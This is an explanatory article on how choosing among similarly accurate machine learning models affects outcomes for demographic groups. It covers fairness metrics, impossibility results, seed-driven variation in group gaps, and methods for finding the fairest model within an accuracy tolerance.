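# Choosing machine learning models by accuracy alone: effects on demographic groups, and how tuning for fairness changes the choice

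## What is model selection, and how are a model's outcomes compared across groups?

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer chooses which of several models trained for the same task to deploy. Developers usually compare the models by aggregate accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right. When the cases are people, such as loan applicants, patients or defendants awaiting trial, two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. One may make most of its mistakes on a minority group while the other's are spread evenly across groups, and a developer who compares only accuracy won't notice the difference. Critics of automated decisions have mostly traced such disparities to biased data. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) argued in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* that the choice among trained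 models is a separate source of disparity.

### From records to a deployed model

The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, programs that sort cases into a positive and a negative class. For example, a lender might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It starts with records of past borrowers, each containing some features (income, existing debts, years in the job) and a label, repaid or not. Training adjusts the model's internal values to fit its outputs to those labels as closely as possible. The trained model gives each new applicant a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the lender uses a threshold to turn scores into decisions, such as approving everyone who scores above 0.5. If the lender raises the threshold, it approves fewer people who would default but rejects more who would repay. If the scores are reliable probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 gives the highest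 accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan has reason to set a higher threshold.

Before training, the developer must set the hyperparameters, such as how deep a decision tree may grow, how big a step the procedure takes at each update (the learning rate), and how heavily it penalises complicated solutions (regularisation). A configuration is one full set of choices about model type, hyperparameters and the sampling of the data. The same configuration can produce many models because training has random parts, such as the order in which the procedure processes the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these parts, and changing it produces a slightly different model.

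Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, sort these decisions by how much the developer knows when making them. Developers make intentional decisions with an understanding of how they affect the model, and conventional decisions out of habit or by accepting defaults. Other decisions are arbitrary, such as the choice of random seed. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed over another, and they can see the difference it makes only after training. Most real decisions mix all three types.

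Developers can't tell in advance which configuration will do best, so they train many and compare them. They score the candidates on a separate portion of the records, the validation data, because a model may have largely memorised the training data. The winner's validation score is slightly inflated because the developer picked it for being high, so developers leave a third portion, the test data, untouched until the end and use it to get an unbiased estimate of the model's performance.

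Software now does much of the work of model selection. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) describes hyperparameter optimisation as a search in which a program tries configurations on a grid, at random or guided by earlier results, to find the one that minimises a quantity the user has specified, such as the error rate. A basic automated system takes in a dataset and an evaluation metric and returns a model, chosen without regard to anything the metric leaves out.

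A single metric can hide large differences in a model's accuracy across classes. Forde and colleagues give the example of an image benchmark with ten equally large classes. A model with 94% overall accuracy might score 94% on every class, or 100% on nine classes and 40% on the tenth. They call the second case pathological and don't expect it in practice.

### Measuring outcomes by group

To compare groups, count four kinds of case within each: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). With N people in the group, its accuracy is (TP + TN)/N, and the other rates are

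$$\text{selection rate}=\frac{TP+FP}{N},\qquad \text{true positive rate}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

A gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates. With more than two groups, the gap is by convention the highest rate minus the lowest.

The **selection rate gap** is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive the favourable decision, whether or not they deserved it. Having equal selection rates is called demographic parity or statistical parity.

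The **true positive rate gap** registers qualified people in one group losing out more often than qualified people in the other.

The **false positive rate gap** needs more careful interpretation because a positive prediction is not always good for the person it concerns. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who won't repay. In a tool that predicts crime, it is a "high risk" label on someone who would not have offended, and a gap means that such people are wrongly suspected more often in one group than in another. A model satisfies equalized odds when its true and false positive rates are both equal across groups. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a software library for fairness assessment, combines the gaps in these two rates into one number by taking the larger.

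**Worst-group accuracy** is a model's accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate. A low value means the model works badly for at least one group, as when facial recognition fails more often on people with darker skin.

Selection rates can also be compared as a **ratio**, the smallest group rate divided by the largest. The same gap can produce very different ratios. Selection rates of 52% and 50% are two percentage points apart and have a ratio of 0.96. Rates of 4% and 2% are also two points apart, but their ratio is 0.5, so people in one group are half as likely to be selected as those in the other. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the ratio to the four-fifths rule in US employment discrimination law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. Researchers have since applied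 the 80% threshold in many other settings. Fairlearn strongly objects to this, arguing that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law and that even there a breach doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in its validation data, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Half of each group would repay. Two candidate models each make 100 mistakes.

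| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Truly positive | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| False negatives | 20 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| False positives | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

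In group B, Model 1 approves 50 of the 100 people who would repay, a true positive rate of 50%. It also approves 10 of the 100 who wouldn't, a false positive rate of 10%. In total, it approves 60 of the 200 people, or 30%. Its decisions are correct for the 50 people it approves who would repay and the 90 it rejects who wouldn't, which gives an accuracy of 140/200, or 70%.

Both models are 90% accurate overall. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies weighted by group size, so for Model 1 it is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Group B's low accuracy has little effect on this average because B makes up only a fifth of the applicants. The models' results by group are very different. Model 1 has a selection rate gap of 20 points (a ratio of 0.6), a true positive rate gap of 45 points, a false positive rate gap of 5 points and a worst-group accuracy of 70%. Under Model 1, a creditworthy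 applicant from group B has a 50% chance of refusal, compared with 5% for one from group A. Model 2 has no gap in any of these rates, and its worst-group accuracy is 90%.

Model 2 makes 40 more mistakes than Model 1 on group A and 40 fewer on group B. The lender may also care about the kind of mistake, since Model 1 approves 30 people who won't repay and Model 2 approves 50. People could disagree about which model is better, but a developer who sorts candidates by accuracy won't consider these differences. That developer would have chosen Model 1 if it had got just one more case right, which would have raised its accuracy to 90.1%.

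### When the measures disagree

In this example, half of each group is truly positive, so the groups have the same base rate. If their base rates differed, Model 2 could not come out even on every measure at once.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. A group's selection rate q depends on its base rate p and on the model's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

$$q = p\cdot TPR + (1-p)\cdot FPR$$

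If two groups share the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$q_A - q_B = (p_A - p_B)(TPR - FPR)$$

The selection rates are therefore equal only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the latter case, the model approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would. If Model 2 keeps its TPR of 90% and FPR of 10% but group B's base rate falls to 30%, the model selects 50% of A and 34% of B, a gap of 16 points. A creditworthy applicant's chance of approval is unchanged.

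Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove this result in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with a hypothetical mortgage bank. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, and a tenth of the 2,000 young workers do. A model that selects 70% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each group selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young workers overall. The bank could instead select 30% of each group and still include 70% of the good payers in both, but it would then select 10% of the bad payers among experienced workers and 26% among young workers. It can make all three rates equal across the groups by selecting only 30% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each, which is equivalent to a lottery.

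A second conflict involves precision, the share of people marked positive who really are positive. It came to public attention in 2016 through COMPAS, a tool that gives defendants in US courts a risk score for reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the second fact leads to the kind of imbalance ProPublica found. Writing PPV for precision and FNR for the false negative rate,

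$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

In her data, which cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The first factor is about 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and the false negative rate are equal for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants must be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Changing the cutoff cannot remove this imbalance as long as precision stays equal.

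Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before any threshold turns them into decisions. They asked for calibration in each group (among people who score 0.7, 70% turn out positive) and for the same average score in both groups among people who turn out positive, and likewise among those who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, go further and prove that a model can satisfy any finite list of such criteria and still fail another, provided the groups' data differ at all. Their standard is demanding because it treats any detectable difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness, including many differences that nobody would object to.

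How much this matters in practice depends on how exact the equality has to be. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers who accepted small disparities found many models that were roughly fair on measures that conflict in theory. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, under which nearly meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two findings are compatible because "nearly" can cover a fairly wide range. In the algebra above, a three-point gap in base rates forces a gap of only 2.4 points in Model 2's selection rates. It therefore makes sense to look at the base rates first, as Bargh and colleagues also recommend doing before enforcing equal selection rates.

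Where the conflict between measures is large, someone has to choose one and accept its limitations. Equal selection rates can be checked without knowing who was truly qualified, which helps when that information is missing. But a company could meet the standard by hiring carefully from one group and at random from the other. Weerts and colleagues point out that when base rates differ, the standard also rules out a model that predicts every outcome correctly. Equalized odds permits a perfect model, but it relies on the labels being right. If past managers underrated women, a model can reproduce that bias and still have equal error rates for both sexes.

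### Near-ties and trade-offs

Exact ties like the one between Models 1 and 2 are rare. What a developer usually has is a crowd of candidates within a point or so of each other. Model multiplicity is the name for this situation: many models that are about equally accurate but differ in their individual predictions or in other properties, as *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines it. The models themselves form a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, define the set by a tolerance ε around a reference model:

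$$R(\varepsilon)=\{\,h : \text{accuracy}(h)\ \ge\ \text{accuracy}(h_{\text{ref}})-\varepsilon\,\}$$

Their reference is the best classifier that the available features allow. That classifier is often unknown, so it has to be estimated, and a different estimate gives a somewhat different set. Setting the tolerance requires a judgement about what difference in accuracy is too small to matter. Ganesh and colleagues use a looser definition that allows several performance metrics, each with its own tolerance. Two models show multiplicity if they agree within those tolerances but differ by more than a stated amount on some other metric. Models 1 and 2 are equally accurate and their selection rate gaps differ by 20 points, so they qualify under almost any tolerances. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, consider it arbitrary to choose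 one member of the set over another based on similar performance scores, and note that the choice could have consequences for particular groups.

A developer weighing two objectives can start by discarding every model that another model beats on one objective and at least matches on the other. The remaining models make up the Pareto frontier. If the objectives are accuracy and a small selection rate gap, Model 1 is discarded because Model 2 is equally accurate and has a smaller gap. If accuracy on group A is added as a third objective, Model 1 stays on the frontier because it is more accurate than Model 2 on that group.

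The frontier also depends on the fairness measure. Forde and colleagues use three hypothetical skin-cancer detectors from an earlier survey. The first is 94% accurate overall, with 89% for women and 99% for men. The second is 91% accurate overall, with 90% for women and 92% for men. The third is 86% accurate for both groups. If the Rashomon set includes models within three percentage points of the most accurate one, the second belongs to it and the third doesn't. All three are on the frontier between overall accuracy and the accuracy gap. If worst-group accuracy replaces the gap, the third is no longer on the frontier, because the second is more accurate for both women and men.

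The first two models remain, and the frontier can't be used to choose between them. Survey respondents overwhelmingly called the first model the fairest, despite its ten-point gap. Forde and colleagues suggest that the answer might change if the disease were breast cancer, which is far more common in women. The second model's extra point of accuracy for women could then mean fewer missed cancers overall, depending on how its errors divide into false alarms and misses.

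## How much do group outcomes differ among models of nearly equal accuracy?

Models 1 and 2 are invented, and real models of equal accuracy might differ less. Researchers have tested this by training the same configuration many times, changing only the random parts of training, and comparing the resulting models' group rates.

### Fifty chest X-ray classifiers

Forde and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2021. They trained CheXNet, a neural network that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays, 50 times with the same hyperparameters and pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training images.

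The 50 models were very close in overall performance, measured by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The range was largest for the condition "mass", where the best and worst models differed by only 0.0227.

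The true positive rate gap between men and women was much less stable. For one condition it varied by 22.58 percentage points across the models, and the largest reported gap is 29 points. Here, a low true positive rate for one sex means more of its sick patients go undiagnosed.

Some of that spread may come from how Forde and colleagues measured it. They set a separate threshold for each model, which affects the true positive rate but not AUC. Two models could therefore rank patients almost identically and still have different true positive rates. The numbers of patients were also small. Some conditions had little more than 50 test cases per sex, and with 50 cases a single patient moves the rate by two points, so a dozen patients could account for the whole 23 points.

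### Millions of models on income, employment and mortgage data

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained about 4 million models to test a rule for when a developer can stop retraining. The models predict whether someone earns over $50,000, whether someone in Alabama has a job, or whether a mortgage application in New York leads to a loan. The researchers drew 45 samples of 3,000 records from each of the three public datasets. They trained 5,000 models on each sample with each method, or 225,000 models for every combination of dataset and method. They kept the hyperparameters the same and varied the random seed and the part of the sample used for training.

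They then measured every model on the complete dataset, which avoids small test groups. The gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often differed by about 20 points between the models with the largest and smallest gaps. Accuracy differed by less than five points in almost every combination. The main exception was random forests (which combine many decision trees) on the mortgage data, where the model with the smallest gap might be about five points less accurate.

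The 20-point difference is between the two most extreme models, and most models were much closer together. The table gives the mean selection rate gap in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Income | Employment | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (1.0) | 7.3 (1.5) | 30.0 (2.1) |
| Random forest | 6.0 (1.3) | 3.2 (1.4) | 19.2 (5.2) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10.9 (1.3) | 6.3 (1.3) | 19.4 (1.3) |

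If the gaps follow a bell curve, a developer who draws ten models from one of these pools should expect the largest and smallest gaps to differ by about three standard deviations. That is 3 points for logistic regression on the income data and 16 points for random forests on the mortgage data. These figures are probably too high for a real developer, who has one dataset, because each pool mixes models from 45 different samples. When logistic regression is retrained on the mortgage data, the gap averages 30 points, so even an unusually lucky run leaves a large disparity.

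Hays and colleagues warn against applying their numbers directly to industry. Lenders often train models on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, with richer credit histories than any public dataset contains, and the researchers expect models trained on larger samples to vary less.

Heilmann and colleagues found that the spread also depends on whose records are used to measure it. They studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and retrained 400 models for each configuration. Even among models whose overall accuracy was within 0.8 points of a baseline, the disparity between men and women differed considerably from one organisation's data to another's. The results reflect both chance and deliberate changes to the number of training rounds and how many organisations took part in each round.

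### Data order and rounding errors

A random seed controls a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training data, among other things. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied these two separately in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They trained small networks to predict income, employment or whether a person in a photograph is smiling, with 50 runs per setting. After each epoch (one full pass through the training data), they averaged two gaps between women and men, one in true positive rate and one in false positive rate.

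When the runs shared a data order but had different starting weights, their gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94 on the income task. When they shared starting weights but had different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The other two tasks gave similar results. Data order therefore caused nearly all the variation.

The last examples before training stops have the most influence. In these experiments the gap kept changing from one epoch to the next, long after overall performance had settled, so stopping an epoch earlier could have produced a noticeably different gap. The researchers also changed the gap deliberately by training finished models for one more epoch on the same data, ordered so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This reduced the gap about as much as established debiasing methods do. Putting three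 low earners in those batches for every high earner widened the gap, with little effect on overall performance.

Groups with few training examples had the least stable predictions. High-earning women were the rarest group in the income data, and their predictions were almost twice as likely as any other group's to change at least once in the later epochs.

Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, trained image classifiers 16 times each with the same seed, data order and starting weights. Neural network software splits its calculations across many processors, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which results come back. Each error slightly changes the next update, and these differences build up over a long training run. In the most extreme case, the gap in selection rates between men and women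 ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across the runs, a spread of 12.6 points.

That classifier had been trained with a debiasing penalty. Standard training on another image dataset gave a range of less than 0.1 points on the same measure, although this is an average over many labels, and individual labels varied more. Hays and colleagues' results also suggest that fairness interventions can make outcomes less predictable. About half of their models had a constraint meant to keep the selection rate gap below 20 points, and the standard deviation was larger with the constraint in all nine combinations of dataset and method. For logistic regression on the income data, it rose from 1.0 to 4.6 points, while the mean gap hardly changed because it was already well below the limit.

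Rounding has much less effect once a model is trained. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran trained models with different arithmetic on processors from several manufacturers. Changing only the arithmetic altered some decisions close to the threshold, but it didn't change the result of any fairness test they had specified in advance, unless they also applied survey weights. Compressing a model had larger effects. A language model with 24 billion parameters selected 54% of people instead of 45% when compressed to an 8-bit format. Its selection rate gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so it passed a test with a 5-point limit that the original failed. When they adjusted the threshold so that both versions selected the same number of people, the compressed version failed too.

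### How much is measurement noise?

Some apparent differences between runs are luck with a particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites an image benchmark on which some seeds differ by 1.3 points in accuracy. Its experiments show that seeds which do well on one set of test images do no better than average on a second set. The models were almost equally good but looked different because the number of test images was limited. This result is about overall accuracy, but the problem should be worse for group rates, since each group has fewer test cases.

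Measurement noise can't explain the whole spread, however. Hays and colleagues measured their models on whole datasets and still found one. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) tested this directly for speech recognition by fine-tuning a model on 460 hours of audiobooks and comparing its error rates for speakers with different accents. Increasing the number of test recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the measurement for a single model nine times more precise. If the differences between seeds had been measurement noise, they should have shrunk, but they stayed almost the same.

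When tested on more audiobooks, the six seeds in the main comparison had word error rates (roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly) within 0.04 points of each other, so they would have looked interchangeable to a developer. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from the public, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on audiobooks did worst. On a third dataset, error rates were highest for Black speakers and varied by 4.68 points across the seeds. That range is wider than the usual margin of error for a single model, which was 1.76 points wide and reflects only the limited test data.

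The seed affected some group gaps much more than others. Ginjala and colleagues combined three seeds with three levels of audio compression, a design setting they expected to affect fairness. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for around 90%. The accent results are harder to interpret than the ethnicity results because seeds with a large accent gap tended to produce worse results for everyone.

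Their experiment partly supports the expectation that larger datasets reduce the variation. With 960 hours of more varied audio, the seed had a larger effect than compression on only 6 of 30 fairness measurements, down from 23. But increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of similar audio had widened the spread between seeds, so the quantity of data alone can't explain the drop.

Other researchers have found very little variation. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) reports that across five runs of one debiasing method, the standard deviation was about half a percentage point on both fairness measures, close to the figure for accuracy. Five runs are too few to reveal rare extremes, but they suggest that a typical rerun would give a similar result.

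Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, are sceptical for a different reason. They trained 101 models on resampled training data, and repeated this for ten divisions into training and test data. Individual models had very different error rates for each group, but when the rates were averaged over many models, most of the gaps between groups fell to a few percentage points or less. On the COMPAS data, for example, logistic regression had an average false positive rate of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. These were new models trained on the COMPAS records, not the commercial tool that ProPublica investigated. One of two exceptions was an older income dataset, where the false negative rates for men and women differed by 6.3 points.

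Cooper and colleagues conclude that much of the unfairness reported on standard benchmarks comes from examining only one model or a handful. This finding is a good reason to doubt claims that a method is inherently biased against a group. It is less reassuring about a deployed system, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out when averaged across many models, but the people affected are subject to only one.

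When base rates differ, average gaps in error rates can also be small while gaps in selection rates are large. In the New York mortgage records, Cooper and colleagues found an average false negative rate gap of 0.7 points between Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants. Hays and colleagues used the same cleaned records and found average selection rate gaps of 19 to 30 points between white and non-white applicants. The two studies compared different groups, so base rates may not be the only reason their results differ.

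### One training run or a whole method?

The variation in group outcomes ranges from a fraction of a point in some studies to more than 20 points in others. Where it is large, a disparity measured on one model describes that training run and is weak evidence about the method that produced it.

Papers that compare methods often overlook variation between training runs. Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from leading conferences and found that only 11 used more than one training run. They then compared 22 debiasing techniques with standard training on seven measures. In 14 of the 154 comparisons, the technique made the disparity worse on average, but a researcher with one run of each could have found an improvement. For example, one technique increased the average score on a measure of bias from 7.4% to 8.7%, but a researcher with a lucky pair of runs would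 have seen a fall from 7.8% to 6.1%.

A single training run can also mislead when a model must meet a fixed limit. Qian and colleagues trained another debiased model repeatedly and compared its disparity with a 20% limit that came up in a US legal case. Two runs with the same seed had disparities of 17.9% and 20.4%, so one passed and the other failed. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) uses these results to argue that the law should treat a training procedure as producing a distribution of possible outcomes.

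Estimating that distribution takes several runs. For the speech model trained on 460 hours, Ginjala and colleagues calculate that the ethnicity gaps of two single-run systems, as fractions of the overall error rate, must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference exceeds what the seed alone could produce. This estimate is approximate because it rests on six seeds. Retraining a large model even six times can take a lot of computation, but the 2023 experiments on data order suggest a check that needs only one run. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gaps at successive epochs of one run had almost the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. A developer can therefore save the model after each of the later epochs and measure how much its gap varies, although the researchers tested this only on small networks. The developer still needs to measure the gap of the model that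 goes into use, because the average over other runs doesn't determine it.

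## Why does overall accuracy leave group outcomes undetermined, and how far can disparity fall at the same accuracy?

Models with the same overall accuracy can have very different gaps between groups, because overall accuracy determines only the total number of mistakes, not how many are false positives or false negatives in each group.

The selection rate gap depends on that division. A group's selection rate is its base rate (BR), plus its false positives and minus its false negatives as a share of its N members:

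$$q_A-q_B=\left(BR_A+\frac{FP_A-FN_A}{N_A}\right)-\left(BR_B+\frac{FP_B-FN_B}{N_B}\right)$$

Moving a mistake from one group to the other, or changing it from a false negative to a false positive within a group, changes the gap without changing accuracy. Take the lender from the earlier example, with 800 applicants in group A, 200 in group B, and 100 mistakes. Half of each group would repay. If every mistake is a refusal of a creditworthy applicant from group B, the lender approves half of group A and nobody from group B. If every mistake is a loan to someone in group B who won't repay, it approves half of group A and all of group B. Both models are 90% accurate, but the first produces a 50-point gap in approval rates in favor of group A, and the second produces a 50-point gap in favor of group B.

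A small group has little weight in overall accuracy, but each mistake within it has a large effect on the group's rates. One more mistake in either group lowers the lender's overall accuracy by the same amount, but it changes group A's selection rate by an eighth of a percentage point and group B's by half a percentage point.

Trained models don't distribute their errors this freely, because many applicants are fairly clear cases and any reasonable model will decide most of them the same way. Good models differ mainly on applicants whose features leave the outcome uncertain.

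### The cost of reversing a decision

Dai and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a model loses by deciding a doubtful case the other way. The reference model for their Rashomon set is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts "positive" whenever a person's true probability p of a positive outcome, given the available features, is above 0.5.

For a person with p = 0.7, the classifier predicts "positive" and is right 70% of the time. The opposite prediction would be right 30% of the time, so reversing the decision adds 0.4 of a mistake on average. In a population of N people, the expected loss of accuracy from one reversal is

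$$\frac{|2p-1|}{N}$$

Reversing a decision that has probability p of being correct adds 0.9 expected mistakes at p = 0.95, 0.2 at p = 0.60, 0.04 at p = 0.52 and none at p = 0.50. Among 1,000 people, one percentage point of accuracy equals ten expected mistakes. A developer willing to give up that point could reverse 11 decisions at p = 0.95, 50 at p = 0.60 or 250 at p = 0.52.

Suppose each group has 500 people, and the best classifier selects 250 from group A and 200 from group B, a gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates. Rejecting 25 of the people selected from group A and accepting 25 of those rejected from group B closes the gap, with 225 selected from each. If the 25 people in group A all have p = 0.52 and the 25 in group B all have p = 0.48, these 50 reversals add two expected mistakes and lower expected accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If the closest available cases have p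 = 0.60 in group A and p = 0.40 in group B, the reversals add ten expected mistakes and lower expected accuracy by 1 point.

Real applicants would be spread over a range of probabilities, so the first part of a reduction in the gap lowers accuracy less than the rest. Suppose the 25 people in group A are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.60, and those in group B between 0.40 and 0.50. Closing the whole gap then lowers accuracy by about 0.5 points. Closing half of it lowers accuracy by only about 0.125 points, because half as many decisions are reversed and the people affected have probabilities that are on average twice as close to 0.5.

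### Finding the fairest model within a tolerance

Any model can be described by listing the people for whom its prediction differs from the best classifier's. Its expected accuracy is the best classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy lost through those reversals, and it belongs to the Rashomon set if the total loss is no more than the tolerance ε. The fairest model in the set makes the reversals that narrow the gap between groups most without losing more than ε.

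This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs items of different weights and values and wants the most valuable load under a weight limit. Here the items are possible reversals. The weight of reversal i is |2pᵢ − 1|, and its value vᵢ is the amount by which it narrows the gap. The limit is Nε, the tolerance expressed as a number of mistakes:

$$\max \sum_i \theta_i v_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \theta_i\,|2p_i-1| \le N\varepsilon,\qquad \theta_i\in\{0,1\}$$

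The variable θᵢ is 1 if the model reverses decision i and 0 if it doesn't.

Knapsack problems are hard in general, but Dai and colleagues found a quick and exact solution for selection rates. If group A has the higher rate, rejecting one more of its members narrows the gap by 1/N_A, and accepting one more member of group B narrows it by 1/N_B. All other reversals widen it. Since every useful reversal within a group narrows the gap by the same amount, the best solution always starts with those that reduce accuracy least, and only the number to make in each group has to be worked out.

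Their algorithm sorts each group's useful reversals by how much of the tolerance each one uses, and selects as many from group A as the tolerance allows. It then removes these one at a time, starting with those that use the most, and adds as many group B reversals as fit, starting with those that use the least. The solution is the best combination it finds. Sorting takes most of the computing time, so the method can handle hundreds of thousands of records.

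Gaps in true or false positive rates need a slightly different method, because how much a reversal narrows the gap depends on p as well as on the group. For example, rejecting someone who is probably qualified changes the expected true positive rate more than rejecting someone who probably isn't. The algorithm starts with the reversals that narrow the gap most per unit of accuracy lost, and stops when the next one would exceed the allowed loss. The result can miss the optimum by about one person's contribution to the rate, which is negligible in a large dataset.

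When the groups differ in size, the fairest model reverses more decisions in the smaller one. With 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, a reversal in group B narrows the gap four times as much as one in group A, so it is worth making even if it lowers accuracy by up to four times as much.

### How small a tolerance closes the gap?

Dai and colleagues applied these methods to three public datasets. They estimated each record's true probability with a logistic regression model trained on other records. The last column of the table gives the accuracy loss at which a model with no selection rate gap exists.

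| Dataset | People | Outcome predicted | Base rates | Reference accuracy | Loss that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | High credit risk | Women 35.2%, men 27.7% | 73.7% | 0.4 points |
| Adult | 46,443 | Income above $50,000 | Women 11.2%, men 30.9% | 84.4% | Just over 2 points |
| Heritage Health | 184,308 | Any days in hospital that year | Over-60s 19.6%, others 10.6% | 86.2% | Under 0.5 points |

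The Adult data have by far the largest difference in base rates, which probably explains the larger loss of accuracy. The results for gaps in true and false positive rates were very similar.

On the Health data, a tolerance of half a percentage point is loose enough to admit a useless model. Only about 14% of the people in that dataset spent time in hospital, so a program that predicts "no hospital" for everyone would be about 85.8% accurate, within half a point of the reference, and would have no selection rate gap. The finding probably doesn't depend on this case, because the researchers saw no notable differences when they estimated the probabilities with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. That reference was 88.8% accurate, three points better than predicting "no hospital" for everyone. Still, when the outcome is rare, a model can lose much of its usefulness with only a small drop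 in accuracy.

The researchers also compared the fairest model at each tolerance with models drawn at random from the same Rashomon set. They treat a random draw as equivalent to choosing on accuracy alone. The random models were much less fair. On German Credit, with a tolerance of 2 points, a developer who drew 40 models and kept the fairest could expect to reduce the gap by 46%, while the optimal method removes the whole gap at a fifth of that tolerance.

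Random models do badly partly because they waste their reversals. In a large dataset, the share of models in the set that reverse a given person's decision approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(C\,|2p-1|\right)}$$

where C is a constant that depends on the tolerance and the dataset. The formula contains p but not the person's group, so a random model is as likely to make a reversal that widens the gap as an equally doubtful one that narrows it. On German Credit, random models at a tolerance of 2 points reverse 12% of decisions on average. The model that closes the gap reverses 11.6% of the decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men, or about 6% overall.

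A model drawn at random from the set also tends to lose nearly as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. On German Credit, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points increases the number of models in the set from about 10⁶⁵ to about 10¹¹⁹. Almost all the models in the larger set therefore lose close to 2 points.

### Can ordinary training reach these models?

These numbers are so large because Dai and colleagues count every way of assigning yes or no to the people in a dataset. With N people there are 2ᴺ assignments, and the Rashomon set contains all those that are accurate enough. Many of these assignments follow no pattern that a training procedure would produce. For example, one might reject a single applicant and accept everyone who closely resembles her. In an earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues accept that some of these models may be "difficult or impossible to find via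 supervised learning".

A developer who trains only one type of model, such as logistic regression, can reach only a tiny part of the set. The researchers trained 1,000 logistic regression models at each tolerance, varying the strength of regularisation, the numerical solver and how the data was split. On average, the models within the tolerance used only about 40% of it on German Credit, 15% on Adult and 2% on Health. They stayed much closer to the reference than random members of the full set did.

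But a narrower search isn't always worse. On the Health data, the logistic regression models offered a better chance of a smaller gap than random draws from the full set. The comparison between random and optimal models therefore shows how much the gap could shrink in principle, but it can't predict how well a search among trained models will do.

Dai and colleagues reply that companies don't have to limit themselves to what one training procedure produces. Their fairest model is equivalent to giving each group its own decision threshold. In the worked example with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, a threshold just above 0.52 for group A and just below 0.48 for group B would close the gap. A company could keep its most accurate model's scores and change only the thresholds. It could also randomise some decisions to reach other models in the set.

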